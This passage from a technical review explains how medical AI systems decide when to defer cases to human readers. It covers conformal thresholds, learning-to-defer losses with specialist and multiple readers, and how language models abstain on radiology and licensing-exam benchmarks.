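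But the 20 remaining patients are a concern. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the software can barely distinguish them from healthy patients, and nobody reviews its confident negative results.

The researchers also tried training the model with extra weight on patients with uncommon conditions. MedFuse's average AUPRC under deferral rose from 0.396 to 0.532, while its overall calibration error more than doubled, from 2.1% to 4.9%. They report that the gains varied widely between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. A developer who chose between the two versions by overall calibration error would have picked the one that did worse under deferral.

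A chest X-ray may show both obvious fluid around a lung and a doubtful nodule. If the software gives one confidence for the whole image, it has to defer both findings or neither. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) gives each finding its own probability, so a rule can defer findings one at a time. Compared with a version of the same model that wrote its findings as text, this reduced the mismatch between probability and accuracy at least ninefold, with little change in accuracy.

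Separate thresholds increase workload. If software deferred each of ten findings on 5% of X-rays, independently, about 40% of X-rays would have at least one deferral. Separate thresholds also require a lot of data. Tang and Chen evaluated the findings on 200 held-out cases, and a finding present in 2% of images would appear in about four of them, too few to set or check a threshold.

### Learned deferral and uncertainty in glaucoma

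A conformal method sets the cut-off for a confidence score, but it can't improve a poor score. If the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, the method can stay within its error limit only by deferring almost everything. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared several ways of producing this score for diagnosing glaucoma from photographs of the back of the eye.

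The study used 101,442 images, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and kept a tenth for testing. Two methods learned during training when to defer. Five others measured uncertainty and deferred when it exceeded a threshold. SWAG, for example, uses a network's training run to produce several slightly different versions of the network and measures how much their answers vary.

If a method defers the right images, accuracy on the rest should rise as it defers more. Balanced accuracy, which gives glaucoma and healthy eyes equal weight, rose with SWAG and two of the other uncertainty measures. It fell steadily with MC dropout, which runs the same network repeatedly with random parts switched off. With the two learned methods, it rose at first, then fell after about 15% of images were deferred for one and 40% for the other. One of these methods had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether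 or not it would have diagnosed them correctly.

The learned methods were also hard to adjust, because each new deferral rate required retraining and a slight change in the penalty for deferring could shift the rate a great deal. Uncertainty thresholds were easier to change, but most scores were bunched near zero, so a small change in the threshold sometimes deferred every image.

The researchers then blurred the test images or added noise. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, only two uncertainty measures, SWAG and a Bayesian neural network, still worked as they should. This favours measuring uncertainty over learning to defer, but the comparison covers only two learned methods and one dataset. The choice of uncertainty measure also mattered at least as much as the choice between the two approaches.

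The hardest test used images from a camera that the models had never seen.

| Method | Original images: glaucoma found, healthy eyes cleared | New camera: glaucoma found, healthy eyes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Several networks combined | 49.4%, 97.6% | 4.2%, 97.4% |
| SWAG | 70.5%, 84.8% | 70.8%, 21.4% |
| Learned deferral, one stage | 64.3%, 85.0% | 58.3%, 51.3% |
| Learned deferral, two stages | 44.2%, 98.1% | 0%, 99.1% |

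These results, obtained without deferral, were so poor that Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on the new images. A clinic would still want to know whether uncertainty had risen on those images, because software that deferred nearly every image from the new camera would at least have failed safely.

The first row is the most worrying for a working service. The combined networks went from finding half the glaucoma cases to almost none, but their false-alarm rate barely changed, so a clinic that monitored only false alarms would have missed the decline.

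### Testing a threshold and resetting it

A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate changes with the deferral rate. To draw one, a researcher ranks test cases by confidence and plots the error rate among the most confident cases as the share kept grows to 100%. The curve starts low and rises if the confidence score is useful, and stays flat if cases are deferred at random.

Software can be more accurate on the cases it keeps and still miss disease. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested software on images from inside the digestive tract, at a different resolution from the training images. Keeping only the most confident 25% of predictions raised accuracy from 68.3% to 85.2%. Specificity was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61.1%, so the software missed nearly four in ten of the abnormal cases it kept. When the researchers instead split the images at random, so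 that test and training images were alike, accuracy on the most confident 25% was 100%, which would have given a hospital no warning of these errors.

Results by condition should include deferral rates as well as errors. *Selective classification under imbalance in multiclass settings* (2026) warns that the usual summaries of a risk–coverage curve can look favourable even when the software defers cases from rare classes far more often than cases from common ones. It proposes averaging over classes so that each counts equally.

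A curve describes many possible thresholds, but a service uses one, and for that one it needs a count of errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* gives a clear example with 1,000 brain scans:

| | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 18 | 12 | 66.7% |
| Kept | 982 | 22 | 2.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 34 | 3.4% |

Deferral was a strong sign of error, since 12 of the 18 deferred scans were errors and a random 18 would have contained fewer than one on average. But the software deferred so few scans that it still kept 22 of its 34 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among kept cases runs from 1.5% to 3.4%, so this test would support a stated limit of 4% but not 3%.

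Checking a low error limit takes many cases. If a hospital finds no errors in *n* kept cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so 100 cases without an error are compatible with a rate of 3%. Each condition and each site needs its own count.

Once the software is in use, clinicians diagnose the deferred cases, but nobody checks the kept ones, which are the ones the error limit covers. Telepathology services had the opposite problem. A hospital using the software therefore has to send a random sample of kept cases for an independent reading. It can't recalibrate on deferred cases alone, because they are harder and would give the wrong cut-off.

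The hospital should write down its rule for resetting the threshold before the first case. If the limit is 2% and the hospital checks 200 kept cases a month, it should expect four errors a month when the true rate is exactly at the limit. Nine or more would occur by chance in only about one month in fifty, so the hospital could respond to nine or more errors by deferring every case until it has recalibrated. This rule is slow to catch moderate changes. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the rule would trigger in only about 40% of months. A larger sample or a running total would catch the change sooner.

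A hospital should reset the threshold without waiting for errors after some changes, such as a new scanner, a new stain, a software update or the first cases from another hospital. It needs fresh labelled cases from the changed setting to set the new threshold, and a separate group of cases to test it. If the hospital keeps adjusting the threshold until the same test cases show fewer than 2% errors, it has no guarantee that the error rate will stay below 2% for new patients.

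## Learning to defer to a particular reader: how specialty enters the decision

A conformal threshold depends on the software's own errors, regardless of who reads the deferred cases. In learning to defer, a developer trains a system to choose between its own answer and a reader's, using past cases that show how often each was right. The cases the system defers therefore depend on what the reader is good at.

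### The loss and the best rule

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) sets out the problem using a system with a classifier, which produces a diagnosis, and a deferral rule, which determines whether to use it. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) keeps this framework but changes how the system learns.

The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, counts errors in the diagnosis the patient finally gets. If the system answers, the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. If it defers, the loss is 1 or 0 depending on whether the reader is wrong, plus a cost *c* for the reader's time and the delay. With *r* equal to 1 for a deferral and 0 for an answer, the loss on one case is

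(1 − *r*) × [software wrong] + *r* × ([reader wrong] + *c*),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose that on a given case the software is right with probability *s* and the reader with probability *p*. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − *s*, and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − *p* + *c*. Deferring is therefore better when

*p* − *s* > *c*,

that is, when the reader's chance of being right exceeds the software's by more than the cost. Choosing the smaller loss on every case also gives the smallest average. Chow's rule is the special case in which deferring costs the same whoever reads the case. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the same rule for a classifier that is already fixed, which is the situation of a hospital that can't alter its approved software.

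The probability *p* describes how often the reader is right on cases that resemble this one in the data available to the software. The reader may also have information that the software lacks, such as a patient's earlier melanoma. That information raises *p* on average, but the software can't predict which patients it will help with.

### One biopsy, two readers

Suppose the software is 80% likely to be right about a skin biopsy and *c* is 0.05. A dermatopathologist, who specializes in skin, would be right on 95% of such biopsies, and a generalist on 75%. The dermatopathologist's advantage of 15 percentage points is well above *c*, so the software should defer. If only the generalist is available, the software should keep the case, because the generalist is 5 points less accurate than the software, even though the biopsy is equally difficult.

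The same thing happens across a whole caseload. The table gives invented accuracies for 1,000 biopsies.

| Type of biopsy | Cases | Software right | Dermatopathologist right | Generalist right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common benign lesion | 700 | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Difficult pigmented lesion | 200 | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| Rare tumour | 100 | 60% | 90% | 70% |

With the dermatopathologist on duty, the software defers the pigmented lesions and the rare tumours, which together make up 30% of cases. With the generalist, it defers only the rare tumours, which make up 10%. The change of reader alone triples the deferral rate, which a manager might misread as the cases getting harder.

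The lower deferral rate is also worse for patients. The service makes 34 errors with the dermatopathologist and 84 with the generalist. Selective risk rises from 2% to 6% because the software keeps pigmented lesions that it often gets wrong. On both days, the software's error rate would have been far higher on the deferred cases than on the kept ones, so the deferrals are a calibrated abstention signal, but a kept case is less safe on the generalist's day.

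Readers who decide for themselves whether to defer would be expected to defer less in their own specialty, although the effect measured in Tucson was small enough to be chance. Software, by contrast, should defer more to a specialist, provided that the specialist is more accurate, which a job title doesn't establish. The rule treats a generalist with a record of 95% accuracy on pigmented lesions exactly like the dermatopathologist.

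### Why training needs a substitute loss

The loss above counts errors, so it can change only when a diagnosis or deferral changes. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, and most of them change neither, so the developer can't tell from the loss which ones were in the right direction. Developers therefore train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. They want it to be consistent, meaning that a flexible enough model with unlimited data would end up with the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag point out that the loss used by Madras and colleagues is not consistent.

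A developer could instead train a diagnostic model and a separate model of the reader's accuracy, then compare their outputs. This also gives the best rule with unlimited data and flexible models. A small model does worse this way because it is fitted to every kind of case, including those the reader handles perfectly. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases in which a simple classifier trained on everything does badly on both. With joint training, the classifier can fit mainly the group where the reader is weak. However, a jointly trained classifier may be poor on the reader's specialty, which matters when the reader is away.

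Their surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible diagnosis. A softmax function converts the network's scores for all options into shares that add up to 1. Training always rewards a larger share for the true diagnosis, and rewards a larger share for "defer" if the reader was right. At the optimum, each diagnosis has a share equal to its true probability divided by 1 + *p*, and "defer" has a share of *p*/(1 + *p*).

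For the biopsy above, the dermatopathologist's *p* is 0.95, so the top diagnosis gets 0.80/1.95, or 0.41, and "defer" gets 0.95/1.95, or 0.49. With the generalist, the top diagnosis gets 0.46 and "defer" gets 0.43. If deferral carries no penalty, choosing the largest share is right both times: the system defers to the dermatopathologist but not to the generalist. To get the reader's accuracy from the "defer" share, a developer has to divide the share by one minus itself.

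This works poorly in a real network, whose shares are only approximately right. A share of 0.49 means an accuracy of about 95%, 0.50 means 100%, and 0.60 would mean 150%. The softmax does not keep the share below one half. A service that charges for deferral needs a usable estimate of *p*, because it has to know how much better the reader is, not just whether the reader is better.

In 2022, Verma and Nalisnick proposed a one-vs-all version, which gives every diagnosis and the deferral option its own yes-or-no classifier with an output between 0 and 1. The deferral output estimates the reader's accuracy directly, so the estimate can't exceed 100%. However, because the diagnoses are scored separately, their probabilities need not add up to 1. Cao and colleagues later designed an asymmetric softmax that treats deferral differently from the diagnoses and also keeps the accuracy estimate between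 0 and 100%.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, completely separate diagnosing a case from predicting whether each reader would be right. One softmax covers the diagnoses, and each reader has a separate yes-or-no output. This matches the best rule, since the probabilities of the diagnoses must add up to 1 but the accuracies of several readers need not. An estimate of a reader's accuracy can be between 0 and 1 and still be wrong, so a hospital would have to check it against that reader's results on new cases.

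### Adding readers can make the software worse

With several readers, the best rule is to find the reader most likely to be right on the case, and pass it to that reader if they are more likely to be right than the software. An extra reader can't make the best possible system worse, because the software can ignore that reader. But in *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that adding readers often made trained systems worse in practice.

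The cause is the denominator in the softmax shares. With one reader it is 1 + *p*, but with several it is 1 plus the sum of their accuracies. Suppose the two leading diagnoses have probabilities of 60% and 30%, a gap of 30 points. With one reader who is right 80% of the time, the gap between their shares is about 17 points. With eight such readers, it is about 4 points. The smaller gap makes the correct diagnosis harder to pick out from limited data, and the classifier underfits, meaning that it fails to learn patterns present in the training cases.

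Montreuil and colleagues describe a related problem in how training cases are weighted. If six of eight readers are right about a case, that case has seven times the influence it would have in ordinary training. Cases that most readers get right tend to be easy, so training gives the most weight to cases where the choice between software and reader matters least.

Liu and colleagues propose PiCCE, a loss that rewards only one reader per case: the one the network currently scores highest among those who were right. The denominator then never exceeds 2, however many readers there are.

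The researchers tested this on two sets of microscope images. MiceBone shows collagen fibres in mouse bone, and its eight readers were professional annotators. Chaoyang contains image patches of colon tissue from a Chinese hospital. Two of the Chaoyang readers were real pathologists, with accuracies of 87% and 91%, and the researchers simulated the others by copying those two accuracy profiles.

| Images and loss | 2 readers: errors, deferral rate | 8 readers: errors, deferral rate |
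|---|---|---|
| MiceBone, standard softmax | 15.2%, 39% | 16.7%, 56% |
| MiceBone, softmax with PiCCE | 15.2%, 31% | 13.4%, 39% |
| Chaoyang, standard softmax | 1.3%, 46% | 3.4%, 59% |
| Chaoyang, softmax with PiCCE | 1.2%, 37% | 2.0%, 49% |

With PiCCE, adding readers improved results on MiceBone but still worsened them on Chaoyang, though by less than with the standard system. On MiceBone, the standard system's deferral rate rose from 39% to 56% on the same images, and its errors also increased. Some of the extra deferrals came from a weaker classifier rather than from harder images or better readers.

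The Chaoyang error rates are surprisingly low. With two readers and the standard loss, the pathologists must have been wrong on fewer than 3% of the images they received, although their overall error rates were 9% and 13%. Either the software was very good at sending each pathologist images they would get right, or the test images were easier than average. The simulated readers also made their mistakes independently, whereas real pathologists often find the same slides difficult.

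Adding readers worsened results most with the one-vs-all loss, which had corrected the estimates of reader accuracy. In a test with photographs and simulated experts on dog breeds, its error rate rose from 46% with 4 experts to 67% with 20, even though each new expert brought knowledge the others lacked. With PiCCE, the error rate stayed at about 42%.

PiCCE has its own weakness, which affects specialists. When two readers are both right, training raises the score of the one who is already ahead and lowers the other's. Montreuil and colleagues show that a small early lead, possibly due to chance, can therefore become permanent. A specialist in rare tumours who starts slightly behind a popular generalist might never get the cases they are best at. Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE leads to the best rule if the best reader on a case adds more to any group of colleagues than another reader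 would, but their result concerns the optimum, and the problem with specialists arises during training, before the optimum is reached.

Giving each reader a separate output avoids this competition. In tests by Montreuil and colleagues, their version was the only one that both stayed stable as readers were added and kept the rare specialists in use. The real data were everyday photographs and a standard land-cover dataset, so the method still needs to be tested with pathologists.

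### Readers who were not in the training data

Hospitals hire new staff and bring in temporary ones. A system trained on one dermatopathologist may defer the wrong cases to that person's replacement, and collecting thousands of diagnoses from each newcomer would be impractical.

*Learning to Defer to a Population*, by Tailor and colleagues (2024), trains on many readers so that the system can adapt to a new one from a small sample of their past decisions. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) explains how this works. A network condenses the sample into a short numerical profile that doesn't depend on the order of the cases. The deferral score depends on both the image and the profile, so the same image can get a high score for one reader and a low one for another. The 2025 paper also uses a reader's sample to predict whether they would have been right on every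 other image in a dataset, which fills in labels there wasn't time to collect.

A small sample leaves the reader's accuracy very uncertain. If a newcomer is right on 17 of 20 biopsies, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 64% to 95%. That range includes the generalist's 75% from the earlier example and ends near the dermatopathologist's accuracy. The method has to make up for the small sample with what it learned from earlier readers, so it can make mistakes when the newcomer is unlike them.

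*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* traces such failures to the fixed position these systems give each diagnosis in a reader's record. Suppose every reader in training was strong on melanoma and weak on basal cell carcinoma. The network can learn to defer suspected melanomas without really using the record, and it will then defer them to a new reader with the opposite strengths. The proposed system has a built-in symmetry, so swapping the names of the diagnoses throughout can't change the decision, which depends on whether the reader is good at the diagnoses in question.

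An earlier version of this work, *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025), reports tests on images of skin lesions, blood cells, retinas and liver tumours. With readers absent from training, its method achieved, at best, a 28% relative improvement over earlier methods. The HAM10000 skin images come without diagnoses by individual clinicians, so at least those readers must have been simulated. Simulated readers usually have simple strengths, such as high accuracy on two diagnoses and guesswork on the rest, so their records are easier to summarize than a real new reader's would be.

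### Readers whose accuracy changes during the day

Even a familiar reader's accuracy can change within a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If the accuracy of the dermatopathologist in the example fell from 95% to 84% by Friday afternoon, the advantage over the software would be only 4 points. Deferral must gain more than 5 points to be worthwhile, so the software should keep biopsies it would have deferred that morning.

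Mou and colleagues make the deferral score depend on time in two ways. The simpler version learns a separate deferral output for each time step, such as each part of a working day. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from case to case and takes the reader's most recent known result as an input. That result is available only for cases the system deferred, and only after the correct answer has been established.

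The medical experiment used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford, with a simulated radiologist. The researchers took the pattern of fatigue from a study of radiology residents, rescaled it to the accuracy of real CheXpert radiologists, and then exaggerated the changes to make differences between methods visible. Average AUROC for the combined system rose from 0.792 with ordinary learning to defer to 0.837 with separate time steps and 0.836 with the recurrent network. As the simulated radiologist tired, the new systems deferred less, while the ordinary one deferred at an almost constant rate.

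These gains would probably be smaller with ordinary fatigue, since the researchers had amplified it. A second test used answers from real people, who had sorted small photographs into ten categories for a dataset called CIFAR-10H. Mou and colleagues trained on simulated versions of three annotators whose accuracy had changed, then tested on the annotators' actual answers. The recurrent network improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points for the three annotators. With only 200 answers from each person, the smallest gain could easily be chance.

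The reader's recent results contributed surprisingly little. In the photograph test with simulated annotators, withholding them lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, because the system had already learned when each annotator usually got worse. This helps in pathology, where the correct diagnosis may not be known for weeks. Recent results mattered more when an annotator departed from the usual pattern. They can also be missing when they are most needed, because software that stops deferring to a tired reader receives no new results to show that the reader has recovered.

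Such a system would also hold an hourly record of each radiologist's mistakes. Mou and colleagues want hospitals to use those records only for deferral, not for monitoring staff. They also say the method needs validation with real clinicians before any high-stakes use.

### Readers who are absent or busy

Sometimes the best reader for a case isn't available. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that receives a list of the available readers with each case, then either defers to one of them or makes a diagnosis itself. It learns as it goes, but only from feedback on whether the option it chose was right, so when it defers to a generalist, it gets no information about what a dermatopathologist would have said.

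The main result is an upper bound on regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed policy of the same type chosen in hindsight. Under the paper's assumptions, the bound grows as the number of cases raised to the power 2/3. With a thousand times as many cases, the bound is only a hundred times larger, so the bound on extra loss per case falls to a tenth. In experiments on synthetic and real datasets, the system changed its choices as the available experts and their reliability changed.

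The method must occasionally choose options at random, because otherwise it could not detect improvement in a reader it rarely selects. Those options include diagnoses, so the system would sometimes give a patient a randomly chosen diagnosis, which a hospital could not allow. The hospital could randomize only the choice of reader, but the guarantee as stated is for the version that also randomizes diagnoses.

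When readers are present but have a backlog, a fixed cost *c* is no longer accurate, because each new deferral waits behind the others. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, replace it with a cost that depends on queue length. Suppose an error costs 1, a review costs 0.05, and each hour of waiting costs 0.02. The readers finish one case every two hours on average. With an empty queue, a deferral costs 0.05 + 0.04, or 0.09. With five cases already in the queue, the new one waits about 12 hours, and the cost is 0.29. Ignoring the effect on later arrivals, which the full method includes, the software should defer when its accuracy is below 91% with an empty queue, or below 71% with five cases waiting. It would therefore defer the 80% biopsy only when the queue is empty.

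Saketos and colleagues tested the method with a small language model answering medical exam questions. Taking the queue into account reduced the total cost when questions arrived faster than readers could answer them, and made no difference when readers could answer each question immediately. The readers were simulated and always right, so specialty played no part. A real service would need to consider both the length of each reader's queue and that reader's accuracy on the case.

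A service may also be able to make a less specialized reader accurate enough for a case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both a reader and an extra piece of information to buy for that reader. Suppose a special stain costs 0.04 and raises the generalist's accuracy on the biopsy from 75% to 92%. Deferring with the stain then has an expected loss of 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.17, lower than the software's 0.20. The same stain might not be worth buying for a dermatopathologist who is already right 95% of the time. The published tests did not use clinicians; one was a fact-checking task in which the system could buy retrieved text.

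### Choosing a reader without retraining

Most of these methods need either many diagnoses from each reader or a large group of earlier readers to learn from. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* avoids both by using conformal prediction sets to choose the reader. When a set contains several diagnoses, the software defers to the reader who has been best at telling them apart.

For a set containing melanoma and a benign mole, the method picks the reader with the highest accuracy on past cases in which both the true diagnosis and the reader's answer were one of those two. A reader with a mediocre overall record can be chosen if their mistakes all involve other conditions. To add someone to the team, a hospital needs only a sample of their past answers.

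The medical test used the HAM10000 skin images, which cover seven types of lesion, and nine simulated readers whose accuracies ranged from 14% to 80%. The method used 840 labels per reader, while the trained methods used 8,000. The table compares the method with the most accurate trained method for each of three diagnostic models.

| Diagnostic model | Conformal routing: accuracy, deferral rate | Best trained method: accuracy, deferral rate |
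|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.6%, 39% | 89.2%, 15% |
| VGG-11 | 90.0%, 37% | 90.2%, 12% |
| DenseNet-161 | 90.8%, 32% | 90.2%, 7% |

Accuracy was about the same, but conformal routing deferred two to five times as many images as the trained method. This was partly because the trained method's classifier had also been trained for longer, so fewer images had to be deferred. Conformal routing might still suit a hospital with few labels and plenty of readers, but probably not one that is short of readers.

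The method can overstate a reader's accuracy. Suppose a reader has seen 20 melanomas and 20 benign moles, got all the moles right, and gave 10 of the melanomas a diagnosis outside the set. The method ignores those 10 answers and gives the reader a perfect score, although the reader's accuracy on the 40 cases is 75%. Requiring readers to choose from the diagnoses in the set would bring the score closer to their performance in use, but would also stop them from giving the correct answer when the set doesn't include it.

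Here, specialty affects only who gets the case, not whether the software defers it. If the prediction set for the biopsy in the earlier example held two diagnoses, the software would defer it on both days, even when the only reader on duty was the generalist, who is less accurate than the software. The deferral rate would therefore stay the same when the rota changed, which makes it easier to interpret as a measure of the software's uncertainty. It could still shift after a larger change of staff, because the researchers chose the error rate for the prediction sets by testing which rate made the software and readers most accurate together.

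## Language models as reviewers: do they abstain when they would be wrong?

Because a language model gives its diagnosis in words, it can also include a confidence rating or answer "I don't know". With screening software and conformal methods, someone else has to turn a numerical score into a deferral. A hospital using a language model could let the model's answer determine when to defer.

In tests, language models often give wrong diagnoses with full confidence. They may have no usable information about which of their answers are wrong, in which case no prompt or penalty will make them defer the right cases. Or they may have that information but answer anyway because training and testing reward answering. In that case, a different scoring rule or a threshold set by the hospital could get them to use it to decide which cases to defer.

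### Scoring an answer in RadLE 2.0

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a set of difficult cases compiled by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes version 2.0, from July 2026, which compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. The models had to rate their confidence from 0 to 4, and they could say "I don't know".

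The maximum score is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. A correct diagnosis at the highest confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one at the same confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. Suppose a model diagnoses lymphoma from a chest scan at the highest confidence, but the patient has sarcoidosis. The model loses 10 points and needs a correct diagnosis at the highest confidence to get back to zero.

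If the chance of being right is *p*, a top-confidence answer scores 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average. This is positive when *p* is above one half, so the scoring matches Chow's rule with a deferral counted as half as bad as an error. Many hospitals would want a stricter rule. A hospital that considered a deferral a tenth as bad as an error would want the model to answer only when it was at least 90% likely to be right.

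If the reward for a correct answer also equals the penalty for an error at the lower confidence levels, reporting moderate confidence is never the best choice. A model with a 60% chance of being right would score highest on average by claiming full confidence, and one with a 40% chance would score highest by saying "I don't know". To reward honest reports of moderate confidence, the penalty for an error has to rise faster with confidence than the reward for a correct answer does.

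The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Models that behave very differently can get similar scores. If every answer carried full confidence, a model could score 760 with 138 correct diagnoses and 62 wrong ones, or with 76 correct diagnoses, no wrong ones and 124 cases passed to radiologists.

RadLE 2.0 therefore has three indices, and a different model led on each.

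| Index | What it measures | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| RadLE-C | Points weighted by confidence, as above | Claude Fable 5 |
| RadLE-A | Accuracy across all 200 cases | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) |
| RadLE-H | Reliability of the model's own answers, share of cases it answers, and success in handing over uncertain ones | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) |

Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. Claude Fable 5 made fewer correct diagnoses than Gemini but scored more points, so Gemini must have lost more points on its errors or reported lower confidence when it was right.

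### What the RadLE scores show about abstention

According to the researchers, several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open-weight models (which anyone can download) and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

That doesn't show that these models could have identified their own errors. A model that answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 80 right would score −400. It could gain 400 points by answering "I don't know" every time, which doesn't require any ability to tell which cases it would get wrong.

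To find out whether a language model abstains when it would be wrong, researchers would need its error rate on the cases it declined as well as those it answered. An "I don't know" response leaves no diagnosis to score, as with the Arizona pathologists' deferrals, but researchers can give the model the same case again without the option to abstain.

The confidence ratings are informative even without that second run. The Decoder reports that several leading commercial models made many misdiagnoses with high confidence. A hospital can't remove those errors with a stricter threshold if the model rates them at the top of the scale. If 30% of a model's top-rated answers are wrong, accepting only top-rated answers still leaves a selective risk of 30%.

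The first version of the test, from September 2025, had only 50 cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared the average scores of four board-certified radiologists and four trainees with those of models that each attempted the cases three times. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 83% for the radiologists, 45% for the trainees and 30% for GPT-5, the best model at the time. Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its ordinary web interface and averaged 57% over three further runs. The web result beat the trainees by only three cases, which could easily be due to chance.

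Gemini was at least 26 points behind the radiologists on the old cases but nearly level with them on the new ones. The model appears to be the same, so the change must come mainly from the cases, the panel or the scoring. Comparing the two versions therefore does not measure progress. Developers have since replaced several of the models in version 2.0, so its ranking is current only as of July 2026.

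### When abstaining pays

A penalty for wrong answers doesn't always make abstention worthwhile. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on the MIR, the exam that decides which specialty posts Spanish medical graduates can choose. A correct answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank scores 0. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, so answering is better than leaving a blank whenever *p* is above 25%.

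A model with a 40% chance of being right should therefore answer on the MIR, where it would gain 0.6 points on average, but say "I don't know" on RadLE 2.0, where a fully confident answer would lose 2. Researchers can't tell from either choice how well the model judges its own answers unless they also know which penalty it was trying to avoid.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues separated the two by not telling the models about the penalty. They asked each model for the number of the correct option and recorded the probability it gave each number. They then decided which answers to leave blank. To estimate the chance that an answer was right, they sorted the model's answers on the other seven exams into ten groups by confidence and used the accuracy of the group that matched the answer's confidence.

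On 1,552 questions, abstaining never improved a model's score. Even the models' least confident answers were right more than 25% of the time. Three of the four models would have ranked among roughly the top 600 to 3,000 candidates, and their scores imply they answered about three quarters of the questions correctly.

This result is weak evidence about whether the models can recognize their errors. Suppose a model is right on 35% of its least confident answers and 98% of its most confident ones. Its confidence predicts its accuracy well, but under the MIR's rules it should still answer every question. At RadLE's threshold of 50%, the same model should abstain on the least confident group.

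MedGemma-27B is a version of Gemma-3-27B with extra medical training, so comparing the two mainly shows the effect of that training. The training made the model less overconfident, but also slightly less accurate and no better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. A hospital that deferred the tenth of cases each model was least certain about would have no reason to expect the deferrals to be better chosen with the medical version.

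The same two models also answered 171 questions that came with a clinical image. Accuracy did not change when the researchers removed the image or replaced it with one from another question, so both models were apparently answering from the text. A model that hardly uses the image would probably fail to detect a wrong or blurred scan, which would give a human reader an obvious reason to defer.

### Four versions of the same question

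MedAbstain, a benchmark from January 2026, tests abstention more directly by changing the question. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, took about 1,000 questions each from MedQA, which uses medical licensing exams, and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. They gave each question to the models in four versions:

- the original question and answers;
- the original question with an added option to abstain;
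- the question with its most important fact removed;
- the question with that fact removed and the option to abstain.

GPT-4.1-mini chose the fact to remove and rewrote the question. The original answer was still scored as correct, so abstaining always counted against a model's accuracy.

The table gives results for AMBOSS when the models answered directly, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The last column, which is not in the original paper, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model chose to answer.

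| Model | Abstained, full question | Abstained, fact removed | Accuracy with fact removed, no option | Accuracy on answered questions with fact removed, option offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 60.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0% | 0% | 51.9% | 48.6% |
| Phi-4 (2024) | 1.4% | 3.9% | 44.6% | 45.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B (2025) | 0.4% | 1.7% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 36.7% | 45.4% | 35.9% | 45.3% |
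| Qwen2.5-14B (2024) | 14.3% | 21.1% | 43.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 7.6% | 10.6% | 39.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-14B (2025) | 23.7% | 31.4% | 32.1% | 35.2% |

Offering models the option to abstain raised abstention far more than removing the fact did. For Qwen2.5-7B, abstention rose from zero to 36.7% when the option was offered, and by less than 9 more percentage points when the fact was also removed. The first rise is expected, because a model can't choose an option it isn't given. The second rise matters more for safety, and it was small in every model.

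Qwen2.5-7B was nevertheless more likely to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. With the fact removed and no option to abstain, it answered 251 of 700 questions correctly. Given the option, it abstained on 318 and got 173 of the other 382 right. If its answers to those 382 stayed the same, it would have got about 78 of the 318 right. Its error rate would then be about 75% on the declined questions and 55% on the answered ones, so these abstentions meet the definition of a calibrated abstention signal. The selective risk of 55% is still higher than any hospital would accept.

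Qwen3-8B abstained less often, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was no higher than its accuracy without the option to abstain. The eight models therefore differ in how well they identify questions they would get wrong.

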